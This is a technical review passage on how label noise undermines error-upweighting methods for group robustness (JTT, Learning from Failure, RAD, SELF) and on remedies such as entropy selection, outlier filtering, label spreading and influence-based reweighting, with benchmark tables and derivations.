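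Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% (96.9%) | 64.8% (94.5%) | 64.9% (91.3%) | 62.9% (89.3%) |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% (86.5%) | 56.5% (67.0%) | 6.0% (13.5%) | 2.7% (10.7%) |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% (94.7%) | 71.0% (91.4%) | 72.6% (85.8%) | 66.0% (89.9%) |
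| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% (95.2%) | 47.7% (92.7%) | 48.0% (89.1%) | 48.5% (85.8%) |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% (91.5%) | 74.8% (81.0%) | 24.5% (35.7%) | 15.1% (25.8%) |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% (87.1%) | 8.0% (21.7%) | 2.7% (8.9%) | 5.2% (23.6%) |

Flipping labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by less than six points on Waterbirds and hardly changed it on CelebA. The collapse of the other two methods must therefore come mainly from the examples they upweight.

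JTT's average accuracies on Waterbirds are particularly telling. Random guessing would score about 50%, while JTT scored 10.7% at the highest noise rate, so swapping all of its answers would have given 89.3%. A model that was merely confused by the noise would not end up so far below chance. The crude model puts the average even lower, at about 5%. That is because average accuracy on this benchmark weights each group by its share of the training data, where the majority groups make up 95%. (The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on each background. Without the weighting, the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training would average about 86%, not the 97.3% they give.)

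An average dominated by the majority doesn't show whether the reversed model was right on the minority, but a small synthetic experiment by Oh and colleagues offers some direct evidence. They generated 1,000 majority points and five minority points in two dimensions, gave 20% of the points random labels, and added JTT's error set 30 times. JTT learned a boundary that favoured the minority and ignored the majority altogether, which they attribute to its focus on the noisy labels. The derivation gives the same outcome for five minority points and at least a hundred or so mislabelled ones.

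### Where the simple model goes wrong

With an upweight factor of about 50, the crude model predicts complete reversal by 10% noise. But at that rate JTT had 56.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 74.8% on CelebA, where it was 27 points ahead of ordinary training. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but, for these experiments, badly underestimates how much noise JTT tolerates.

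One possible reason is that the identification model memorised wrong labels, since an example whose wrong label it has fitted never enters the error set. With $\lambda=50$ and 10% noise, it would need to have fitted at least 84% of the flipped labels in the majority for the right labels there to outweigh the wrong ones. That threshold rises to 94% at 20% noise and 97% at 30%. Memorisation might explain part of the Waterbirds result, since the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise labels in 50 passes over fewer than 5,000 images. It's a poor explanation for CelebA, where the model was trained on each of about 160,000 images only once.

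Model selection could also have helped. Oh and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which would favour a point in training before the model had fully fitted the wrong labels. On CelebA at 20% noise, worst-group accuracy had a mean of 24.5% and a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that luck and timing mattered. Some runs probably kept almost all of their worst-group accuracy while others lost most of it. A threshold that depends only on $\lambda$ and $\eta$ can't account for this variation between runs.

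CelebA also doesn't match the assumption that the identification model uses the attribute alone. The makeup of its error set suggests that the model predicts "not blond" for nearly everyone, so the rare class, blond people, takes the place of the minority in the derivation. Mislabelled non-blond people enter the error set along with blond people, and past the same threshold the final model should predict "blond" for nearly everyone. Its average accuracy would then be about 15%, the share of training images that show blond people, compared with the 25.8% that JTT scored at 30% noise.

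JTT could also do better than 2.7% on Waterbirds with noisy labels. Liu and colleagues expect it to do at least as well as ordinary training if the validation set is large enough, since $\lambda$ can always be set to 1. An engineer with a clean validation set and a wide enough search would presumably have turned the upweighting down or off and ended up near 63%. That would avoid the very low accuracy but give up most or all of JTT's benefit.

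### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure has no fixed upweight factor, so the threshold doesn't apply to it directly, but it has a similar weakness because its weights compare the losses of its two networks. If the second network begins to memorise a mislabelled majority example, its loss on that example falls while the biased network's loss stays high. The example's weight then rises towards 1, which speeds up the memorisation. The same feedback is meant to help with minority examples.

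On CelebA, 10% noise lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 8.0%, a far worse result than JTT's. The method held up on Waterbirds, but even with no added noise it was only 2.3 points better than ordinary training, which suggests that its weights had little effect there. Oh and colleagues set $q$, which controls how strongly the first network favours examples it already fits, to 0.001 on both datasets, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen 0.5. The lower value leaves the first network almost unbiased, so these runs may not show the method at its best.

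JTT's resilience on Waterbirds doesn't seem to be general. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, ran the published code for Learning from Failure on coloured digits and for JTT on Waterbirds, changing only the labels. Both methods fell below ordinary training as the noise increased. The stated noise rates overstate the share of wrong labels, because each replacement label is drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the true one. With two classes, half of the replaced labels stay right, so a nominal rate of 20% flips only 10% of all labels. JTT therefore failed on Waterbirds with less noise than the stated rates suggest.

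Ahn and Yun also found that the methods' scores for correctly labelled minority examples overlapped with those for mislabelled majority examples, as expected from the derivation. The scores for mislabelled minority examples overlapped with both. In the two-class model, mislabelled minority examples leave the error set only because there is just one possible wrong label. With ten digits, only one of the nine wrong labels matches the image's colour, so most mislabelled minority examples stay in the error set.

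The number of classes matters even more in the second round. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on coloured digits with random labels for 1% of the training images. JTT reached 99.3% accuracy, while Learning from Failure reached 63.9% because its training collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered. JTT's result fits the arithmetic, since with ten classes the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 991 before any one wrong digit outweighed the right one. Two-class problems like Waterbirds are the worst case for JTT, because every mislabelled example of one class has the label of the other.

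### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining on held-out data can fail in the same way. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, flipped labels in the held-out data and tested two such methods that rely on errors. RAD collects the errors of a heavily regularised linear model and upweights them, much as JTT does. SELF, in the version tested, takes the misclassified examples with the highest loss, balances the classes, and retrains the last layer on those examples alone. These were the worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten random draws of the noise:

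| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CivilComments | RAD | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| CivilComments | SELF | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Coloured digits (two classes) | RAD | 93.4% | 89.6% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
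| Coloured digits (two classes) | SELF | 92.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 90.6% |

SELF on Waterbirds is the closest match to the derivation. It leaves out every correctly classified example, which is like setting $\lambda$ to infinity, so no amount of noise is safe. If the original network classifies the majority images correctly, every majority image in SELF's retraining set has a wrong label. Upweighting by the true groups instead gave 90.9% at 10% noise and 84.8% at 30%, so the retraining data still contained enough information for a good classifier.

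The other results are mixed. On CelebA, RAD's worst-group accuracy was almost unharmed at 10% noise but fell to zero at 20% in every draw, while SELF's levelled off at about 60%. Neither method suffered much on the coloured digits. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being easy, but on an easy dataset the initial model should also easily predict the true class of every mislabelled example, which would put them all in the error set. The simple model doesn't explain why SELF held up there. SELF's accuracy also stayed flat on CivilComments, but this is little evidence of robustness because it did badly on that dataset from the start.

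A more recent result suggests that mislabelled examples may not always take over. CreDRO, the method described in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), upweights the examples with the highest loss in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, it did better than a version that upweighted examples at random, even with 10% and 20% label noise. The proposed explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while minority examples have consistently high ones, so mislabelled examples rarely dominate the selection for long.

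This is weak evidence about JTT. The experiment measured how well ensembles deal with data unlike their training data and didn't track accuracy on minority groups. Wrong labels also have less effect with ten classes, as in the digits test. JTT collects its errors at a single point in training, so it can't benefit from any difference in how steady the losses are.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness by poisoning the data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that amplify suspected minority examples also amplify poisoned ones, in one case raising the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

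### Wrong labels that nobody planted

All the noise so far was artificial, apart from the attacker's. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for real annotation errors in two text datasets, MultiNLI and FEVER. FEVER pairs claims with evidence, and the task is to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. As in MultiNLI, negation words are the spurious attribute, and 86% of the FEVER claims containing one are labelled "refutes".

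Chen and colleagues flagged training examples as outliers if the network's internal representation of them lay unusually far from the average for their class. They then checked random samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset by hand:

| Dataset | Annotation errors in 100 outliers | Annotation errors in 100 other examples |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24 | 1 |
| MultiNLI | 10 | 4 |

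One of the FEVER errors is the claim that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968. The evidence gives the year as 1998, but the recorded label is "supports". The model correctly predicted "refutes", but the example went into the error set because the prediction didn't match the label.

The FEVER difference is far too large to be chance, but the MultiNLI difference could well be. The audit shows that real annotation errors end up in error sets, but it doesn't measure what share of an error set is mislabelled. This is because, by Chen and colleagues' definitions, both samples come from the whole training set, and the outliers are a small part of it (they found 2,077 in the FEVER error set, from a training set of about 178,000).

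JTT didn't collapse on either dataset. In Chen and colleagues' runs it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.6% to 50.5% on FEVER, which is well within the variation between runs, and from 72.0% to 75.5% on MultiNLI. (The MultiNLI gain is larger than the two later comparisons discussed above found, but Chen and colleagues used a longer list of negation words, which changes the groups.)

The threshold may explain why natural noise did so little damage here. Chen and colleagues only considered upweight factors from 1 to 4. Suppose 4% of majority labels are wrong, the rate among the ordinary MultiNLI examples they checked, and treat the problem as having two classes. Wrong labels would then have about 14% of the weight in the majority groups with $\lambda=4$, and about 68% with $\lambda=50$. The same annotation errors could therefore be harmless with the settings used for text but very damaging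 with those used for images.

Oh and colleagues used naturally noisy data to test predictions of how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In the two public datasets they used, Davis and KIBA, differences in laboratory conditions make the recorded strengths unreliable. Davis also lists every value below 5 as 5. A model can do fairly well with the shortcut of looking only at the drug or only at the protein. The groups are the individual drugs and the individual proteins.

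JTT can't run on a regression problem, because there are no classes to get right or wrong. Oh and colleagues therefore built a similar baseline called "hard", which takes the 500 examples with the highest loss after a first round of training and repeats them in a second round. On Davis, it raised the average squared error from 0.268 under ordinary training to 0.299, and the worst group's error from 0.860 to 1.196. They report no improvement on KIBA either.

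They blame the repeated noisy measurements, which is plausible, but the experiment can't separate noise from other causes of high loss. Nobody knows which of the 500 measurements were wrong, and there is no clean version of the data to compare with. Some may have been accurate measurements of unusual molecules.

### What random flips leave out

Random flips hit every kind of example equally often, and real annotation errors probably don't. If the noise rate is $\eta_{\min}$ in the minority and $\eta_{\text{maj}}$ in the majority, the precision formula becomes

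$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi(1-\eta_{\min})}{\pi(1-\eta_{\min})+(1-\pi)\,\eta_{\text{maj}}}$$

With a 5% minority and 10% noise only in the majority, precision is 34%, almost as low as with noise in both groups. With 10% noise only in the minority, it is 100%, because the flipped examples drop out of the error set. The overall noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the noise will hurt JTT. Jo and colleagues find that noise concentrated in minority groups does more harm than evenly spread noise to a method that corrects labels by consulting similar examples, so the most damaging pattern depends on the method.

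Annotators may also use the same shortcut as the model. Someone labelling photographs in a hurry might be more likely to call a landbird a waterbird if it is standing by a lake. Such errors make minority examples look like majority examples. They would remove the examples that the error set is meant to capture, without contaminating it. Experiments with random label flips don't reveal this loss.

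Real errors also tend to involve ambiguous examples. A randomly flipped label usually belongs to a typical image, which the identification model confidently classifies as its true class. A blurred photograph that an annotator mislabelled may confuse the model too, and could have closer to a 50% chance of entering the error set. Random flips might therefore overstate how reliably wrong labels end up there. The rate of wrong labels also varies widely. Oh and colleagues cite image datasets with up to 40% of labels wrong, while Chen and colleagues found between one and four errors per hundred ordinary examples.

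Perhaps the biggest difference is that Stromberg and colleagues chose their settings using clean validation labels, whereas in practice these labels often come from the same annotators as the training labels. Since groups are defined partly by the label, a wrong validation label also puts the example in the wrong group. The Waterbirds training data has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land. If a validation set had the same proportions and 10% of its labels were flipped, the group recorded as "waterbirds on land" would contain about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds. A perfect classifier would score about 13% on that group, while a model with the reversed shortcut, which calls every bird on land a waterbird, would score 100%.

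## Telling mislabelled examples from minority examples

Methods for noisy labels and methods for minority groups treat high-loss examples in opposite ways. Noisy-label methods usually trust the low-loss examples. Co-teaching, for instance, trains two networks side by side, and each learns from the low-loss examples that the other selects. JTT and Learning from Failure, which target minority groups, give extra weight to the high-loss examples that Co-teaching would leave out. But a high loss can come from a wrong label or from a rare case, as Oh and colleagues point out. Brodley and Friedl had already warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) that an exception to a general rule can look like a labelling error, and called telling the two apart a key question.

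Without its noise term, the margin formula from Wang and colleagues gives a mislabelled majority example a margin of $-(\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2+\beta\lVert v\rVert^2)$ and a correctly labelled minority example a margin of $\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2-\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$. If the model uses only the shortcut, $\alpha$ is zero and the two margins are equal, so no loss threshold can separate the examples. If the model has also learned some of the real evidence, the mislabelled example has the higher loss. That suggests discarding the examples with the highest losses and upweighting those just below, but Ahn and Yun found that the scores overlap in practice, and an engineer would still have to guess how many examples to discard.

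Making training resistant to label noise isn't enough either. Oh and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy, a loss that gives less weight to examples the model gets badly wrong. On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, it raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%, but worst-group accuracy only from 48.5% to 52.6%.

Stromberg and colleagues tried a different noise-robust loss in the identification step of RAD, a last-layer method that upweights errors much as JTT does. A robust model still predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, so its prediction disagrees with the label and the image enters the error set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% at 10% noise and 46.5% at 20%. On the coloured digits, it was 47.2% at 20% noise, compared with 89.5% for RAD with its usual loss. Fixing the identification step therefore requires information besides the loss.

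### Predictive entropy

Oh and colleagues proposed END (entropy-based debiasing) in 2022. It selects the examples that the identification model is unsure about, whether or not it gets them right. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, entropy is highest (0.69) when the model gives each a probability of one half, and it drops to 0.06 when the model is 99% sure. The recorded label doesn't appear in the formula, so a wrong label can only affect an example's entropy through its influence on training.

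Oh and colleagues prove that entropy is a good guide in the same idealised setting as their result on high-error examples, where a linear model fits noisy labels using $d$ independent features. Write each feature as +1 or −1, and let feature $i$ be +1 with probability $p_i$ in one class and $p_i'$ in the other. Both probabilities are at least $\epsilon$ away from 0 and 1, and they differ from each other by at least $\epsilon$. For an example whose true class is the first one, define

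$$\Psi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}s(p_i,p_i')\,x_i$$

where $s$ is positive for features that are more common in that class and negative for the others. (The other class has the same score with the roles swapped.) A low score means that the example has few of the features typical of its true class. The theorem covers the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest entropy. If $\delta$ is small enough and $d$ large enough, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of them are among the lowest-scoring $\epsilon$ of their class. This holds for any noise rate below one half.

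The formula for the fitted coefficients in the same proof explains why noise does so little damage:

$$\beta_i(\eta)=(1-2\eta)\,\beta_i(0)$$

Randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks every coefficient to 40% of its clean value. The model becomes less confident about every example, but the order of the examples by entropy stays the same. Since the flips are random and entropy selection ignores the labels, wrong labels are no more common among the selected examples than in the data as a whole. Correct labels therefore outweigh wrong ones however large $\lambda$ is, so JTT's reversal can't happen here.

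The theorem shows only that high-entropy examples are atypical of their class, because the score counts both genuine and spurious features. Many hard majority examples are also atypical.

It also depends on a model that predicts the true class of nearly every example, so that an atypical example lands close to the decision boundary. This may not hold for a network with a strong shortcut. Entropy depends on the size of the margin, not its sign. For a minority example that size is $\left|\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2-\beta\lVert v\rVert^2\right|$, which is small only if the shortcut and the real evidence roughly cancel out. If the shortcut dominates, the model is confidently wrong about waterbirds on land. Their entropy is then low, so END would miss them, although JTT would find them.

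END tries to avoid this through the way it trains the identification model. The procedure is:

1. Train the identification model on the noisy data with a noise-robust loss and a penalty on confident predictions, adding random noise to every weight update.
2. Save the weights at intervals (every five passes over the data on Waterbirds), average the predictions of the saved models, and compute each example's entropy.
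3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the entropies and select the examples above a chosen upper percentile of it.
4. Add many copies of the selected examples to the training data (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA) and train the final model in the ordinary way.

The robust loss is the mean absolute error, which for a single example equals $2-2p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. When $p$ is 1%, the gradient of this loss is about 50 times smaller than that of the usual cross-entropy loss, so training does little to make the model memorise labels it gives a low probability. However, the model also gives a low probability to the labels of minority examples. In a two-dimensional test, a model trained with this loss alone made confident but wrong predictions on the minority points, and adding the confidence penalty made those predictions uncertain. Averaging over the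 randomly perturbed weights is meant to make the uncertainty estimates more reliable.

Oh and colleagues tested these two ingredients at 30% noise. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Identification model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, no penalty | 71.6% | 61.1% |
| Robust loss only | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Confidence penalty only | 45.9% | 61.8% |
| Both (END) | 81.8% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, using only one of the two components gave worse results than using neither, and worse than ordinary training (62.9%). How well selection by entropy works evidently depends on how the first model is trained. On CelebA, the robust loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

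Across noise levels, END was much steadier than the error-based methods:

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |

SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) learns from a validation set with group labels to guess the groups of the training examples. It beat END on clean data and on Waterbirds with 10% noise. The latter result is hard to reconcile with Oh and colleagues' statement that END consistently outperforms the other methods on noisy data. On clean data, END was also slightly behind JTT (84.6%) on Waterbirds and about level with it on CelebA. END therefore helps mainly when the labels are quite noisy.

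The selected set is still far from pure. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, minority images made up at most 30% of it, compared with 5% of the training data. If 30% of those minority images had wrong labels, as the theorem would suggest, about 21% of the set would be correctly labelled minority images. That is roughly twice the 11% the previous section's simple model gives for an error set.

END can also handle regression, using the disagreement among the saved models as its measure of uncertainty. On the Davis drug-binding data, it lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.860 under ordinary training to 0.785. This reduction is well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that END helps with real noise is weak.

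Real label noise may also be harder for END than random flips, because annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous images, which END is also likely to select.

### Distance from the class average

Chen and colleagues kept JTT's error set and tried to clean it. Their method, JTT-m (2022), removes the outliers described in the previous section from the error set and upweights the rest as usual. It measures the distance of an example's internal representation $x$ from the average of its recorded class as

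$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the class average and $\Sigma_y$ is the class's covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the class is more spread out. JTT-m treats an example as an outlier if its distance is improbable under a chi-squared distribution at the 0.001 level.

For normally distributed data, the chi-squared distribution's degrees of freedom would equal the number of dimensions in the representation. Chen and colleagues instead tried 4, 5 and 6 and kept the value with the best worst-group accuracy on FEVER's validation data, so the cut-off is a tuned setting.

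On MultiNLI, the filter raised worst-group accuracy from JTT's 75.5% to 77.3% over five runs, a statistically significant gain, without changing average accuracy. On FEVER, worst-group accuracy was nearly unchanged (50.5% with JTT and 50.2% with the filter), while average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. The only FEVER group that improved significantly was refuted claims with a negation word, where the negation shortcut works. Accuracy on that group rose from 93.8% to 96.2%.

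The filter almost certainly removes valid examples as well as errors, since most of the outliers that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were not annotation errors. The removed examples came almost entirely from supported claims in FEVER and entailments in MultiNLI, while every other group lost less than 1% of its error-set examples. FEVER's worst group is supported claims with a negation word, so it belongs to a class that the filter reduced. MultiNLI's worst group lost few or no examples, and only that group improved.

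There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with small groups. Take any set of examples that makes up a share $m$ of its recorded class. However far the set's centre lies from the rest of the class, its squared distance from the class average can't exceed

$$\frac{1-m}{m}$$

because the set itself stretches the covariance in its own direction. Claims with a negation word are 1,267 of the 100,570 supported claims in FEVER, so their limit is about 78. A chi-squared cut-off at the 0.001 level lies between 18 and 23 for four to six degrees of freedom, so the filter could flag such a group wholesale. If 10% of a class were mislabelled examples from one other class, their limit would be 9, well below the cut-off.

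Individual examples can lie further out than the centre of their set, so the filter would still catch some of the mislabelled ones. But the calculation suggests the filter works best when errors are rare, and that very small minority groups are at the greatest risk. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the errors already present in the two datasets, so its behaviour under heavy noise is unknown.

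### Agreement with neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for misclassified examples. They use a trained network to find, for each example in a held-out set with noisy labels, the $k$ examples with the most similar internal representations. They then replace the example's label with the majority label among those $k$. This can be repeated for several rounds, but they found that one round corrected most of the noise. RAD or SELF is then run on the corrected labels.

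The vote works well if an example's neighbours share its true class. If they all do, and each label is independently wrong with a probability of 10%, most of five neighbours will have wrong labels in 0.9% of cases. At 30% noise, the rate is 7.8% with 11 neighbours and 1.0% with 31. Stromberg and colleagues also found that the best $k$ grows with the noise.

A larger $k$ brings in more distant neighbours, which are less likely to share the example's class. On the coloured digits, each class forms several clusters, some of which may be closer to the other class than to the rest of their own. Accuracy there fell when $k$ or the number of rounds grew too large.

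Spreading the labels first changed the worst-group accuracies as follows:

| Dataset | Method | 30% noise, no spreading | 10% noise, with spreading | 20%, with spreading | 30%, with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 19.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | 0.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | RAD | 0% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | SELF | 60.7% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |
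| CivilComments | RAD | 54.4% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | SELF | 60.0% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 61.3% |
| Coloured digits | RAD | 88.8% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Coloured digits | SELF | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

On Waterbirds at 30% noise, RAD with spreading even did slightly better than upweighting by the true groups (84.8%), probably because knowing an image's group doesn't correct its label. SELF's results still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points on CelebA at 10% noise. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to SELF's random subsampling.

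These are the best results under heavy noise of any method here that doesn't train on group labels, but the test was mild because only the retraining data were noisy. The networks that produced the representations had learned from clean labels. Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that representations are fairly robust to label noise, but they didn't test this. They also copied END's figures from Oh and colleagues, who trained the whole network on noisy labels, so RAD's higher scores don't show that label spreading is better than entropy.

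A bigger worry is that the vote may give correctly labelled minority examples the wrong label. If a network represents images largely by their background, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land will be landbirds on land. The vote will then relabel the waterbird as a landbird, erasing a minority example that RAD needs to find.

The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about this danger, because the retraining images came from the validation set, where the background is no longer correlated with the type of bird. Waterbirds on land therefore had plenty of other waterbirds on land near them. The results without noise don't measure the harm either, since Stromberg and colleagues set $k$ to 1 there, which in effect turns the vote off. The CelebA result is more reassuring, because RAD with spreading lost less than a point between clean data and 10% noise. Counting how many correctly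 labelled minority examples the vote relabels would settle the question.

### A small trusted set

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a set of examples with known groups and reliable labels to decide how much every other example should count. Their method, GSR, first sets aside a random 10% of the training data and trains a network on the other 90% in the ordinary way. It then freezes everything except the last layer and repeats these steps 50 to 100 times:

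1. Retrain the last layer on the held-out 10%, using the current example weights (all equal at the start).
2. Measure the loss of each group in the trusted set.
3. Estimate how a small increase in each held-out example's weight would change those losses, counting the groups with high losses most.
4. Raise the weights of the examples that would help and lower the weights of those that would do harm, with zero as the minimum.

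The estimate in step 3 is an influence function. For held-out example $i$ and trusted group $g$, it is

$$I_{i,g}=-\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

where $\nabla L_g$ is the gradient of the group's loss, $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's own loss, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example would reduce the group's loss. For a whole network $H$ would be enormous, but for the last layer alone it is manageable, and with a standard regularisation term the formula gives the exact rate of change. Leaving $H$ out lowered worst-group accuracy on all four standard datasets, by 5.4 points on Waterbirds.

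Influence can distinguish examples that have the same loss. In a two-class problem, the last-layer gradient is $(p-y)\,x$, where $x$ is the example's representation, $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and $y$ is the recorded label, 0 or 1. Changing the label flips the sign of $p-y$, which turns a helpful example into a harmful one.

A mislabelled majority example is a more difficult case because it can accidentally help a minority group. For example, training on a waterbird on water labelled "landbird" weakens the link between water and waterbirds, which helps landbirds on water. In the margin model, ignoring curvature, the benefit to that group is proportional to $\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2$, compared with $\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2$ for a genuine landbird on water, so the genuine example always helps more. The mislabelled example also raises the loss of trusted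 waterbirds on water, which GSR takes into account because the trusted set covers every group.

On data without added noise, GSR reached worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. These accuracies are well above JTT's published figures and slightly better on average than group DRO's. However, GSR also lowers average accuracy. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 92.1% under ordinary training to 85.9% under GSR.

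Qiao and colleagues tested GSR under label noise by giving up to 40% of the held-out examples a wrong label. They describe the resulting drop in worst-group accuracy as minimal. On Waterbirds, GSR assigned weights close to zero to almost all of the mislabelled minority images.

That is encouraging, but the noise affected only the held-out 10%. The network had learned its representations from clean labels, and the trusted and validation sets were also clean. The held-out part of Waterbirds contains 479 images, of which only about 24 would be from the minority group at the usual proportions. The finding about their weights is therefore based on roughly ten mislabelled images.

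The trusted set for Waterbirds had 600 images, more than the noisy set it was meant to clean. Deep feature reweighting, a simpler method that retrains the last layer directly on a group-balanced validation set, also reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds, and noise in the held-out images wouldn't affect it. So the Waterbirds noise test doesn't show that the noisy images were worth using. The evidence for GSR is stronger on MultiNLI, where it beats deep feature reweighting by 3.8 points on clean data.

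Like GSR, the optimal transport method of Jo and colleagues (2026) addresses both problems using a small sample whose groups are known.

### What each method has to assume

| Method | Information besides the loss | What has to be true | Wrong labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | The model's uncertainty | The model is unsure about minority examples, and wrong labels aren't concentrated among ambiguous ones | Random flips in the data that trained the network |
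| JTT-m | Distance from the class average | Wrong labels are rare and lie further out than valid minority examples | Existing annotation errors only |
| Label spreading | Labels of similar examples | Minority examples lie closer to their own class than to the class their background suggests | Random flips in the retraining data; the network learned from clean labels |
| GSR | Effect on trusted examples | The trusted set has correct labels and covers every group | Random flips in 10% of the training data |

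All of the methods use some group labels, because the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. GSR also needs group labels to compute its weights.

The assumptions matter most if annotators follow the same shortcut as the model and label many waterbirds on land as landbirds. JTT would leave these mislabelled images out of its error set. END could do worse, because it ignores the recorded label and would upweight mislabelled images along with correctly labelled ones. Label spreading could correct the wrong labels if most waterbirds on land were still labelled correctly, but if most were mislabelled, the vote would spread the mistake to the rest. GSR should push the weights of the mislabelled images towards zero, provided that whoever labelled the trusted set didn't make the same mistake.

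## When minority examples are fitted early

An error set is also useless if the minority examples aren't in it. This can happen because the identification model trains for so long that it memorises them. It then classifies those images correctly but still fails on new minority images, because it still relies on the shortcut for images it hasn't memorised. The minority examples can also be missing because the model never relied more on the spurious attribute than on the real evidence, so it classified most of them correctly from the start. Stopping the training earlier can prevent memorisation, but it can't help in the second case.

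### A two-feature example

A small calculation shows when each of these happens. It is new, not taken from the papers below. Let each example consist of two numbers,

$$x=(y\,s_c,\ a\,s_a)$$

where $y$ is the label and $a$ is the spurious attribute, both coded as +1 or −1. The attribute equals the label with probability $p$. The constants $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the strengths of the genuine evidence and of the attribute.

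Train a logistic regression from zero weights. The first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of the average of $y\,x$. Since $y\cdot y$ is always 1 and $y\cdot a$ averages $p-(1-p)$, that direction is $(s_c,\ (2p-1)s_a)$. For a minority example, where $a=-y$, the margin after this step is proportional to

$$s_c^2-(2p-1)\,s_a^2$$

The model misclassifies the minority only if this is negative, which requires $s_a/s_c$ to exceed $1/\sqrt{2p-1}$. The attribute must be about 1.05 times as strong as the genuine evidence if it agrees with the label in 95% of examples, and about 1.41 times as strong if it agrees in 75%.

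Now continue training in small steps. Let $r_{\text{maj}}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label on majority and minority examples. The minority margin changes at a rate proportional to

$$(1-p)\,r_{\min}\,(s_c^2+s_a^2)-p\,r_{\text{maj}}\,(s_a^2-s_c^2)$$

Both probabilities start at one half. If the attribute is above the threshold, the minority margin falls at first. As the model fits the majority, $r_{\text{maj}}$ shrinks, and the margin eventually starts to rise and becomes positive again. With $p=0.95$ and an attribute twice as strong as the genuine evidence, the rise starts when $r_{\text{maj}}$ has dropped to about 9% of $r_{\min}$. The minority examples are therefore in the error set for only a limited period, and an engineer has to stop training during that period.

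If the attribute is below the threshold, the minority margin rises at every step because $r_{\min}$ is never smaller than $r_{\text{maj}}$. The minority is therefore not in the error set at any stopping time.

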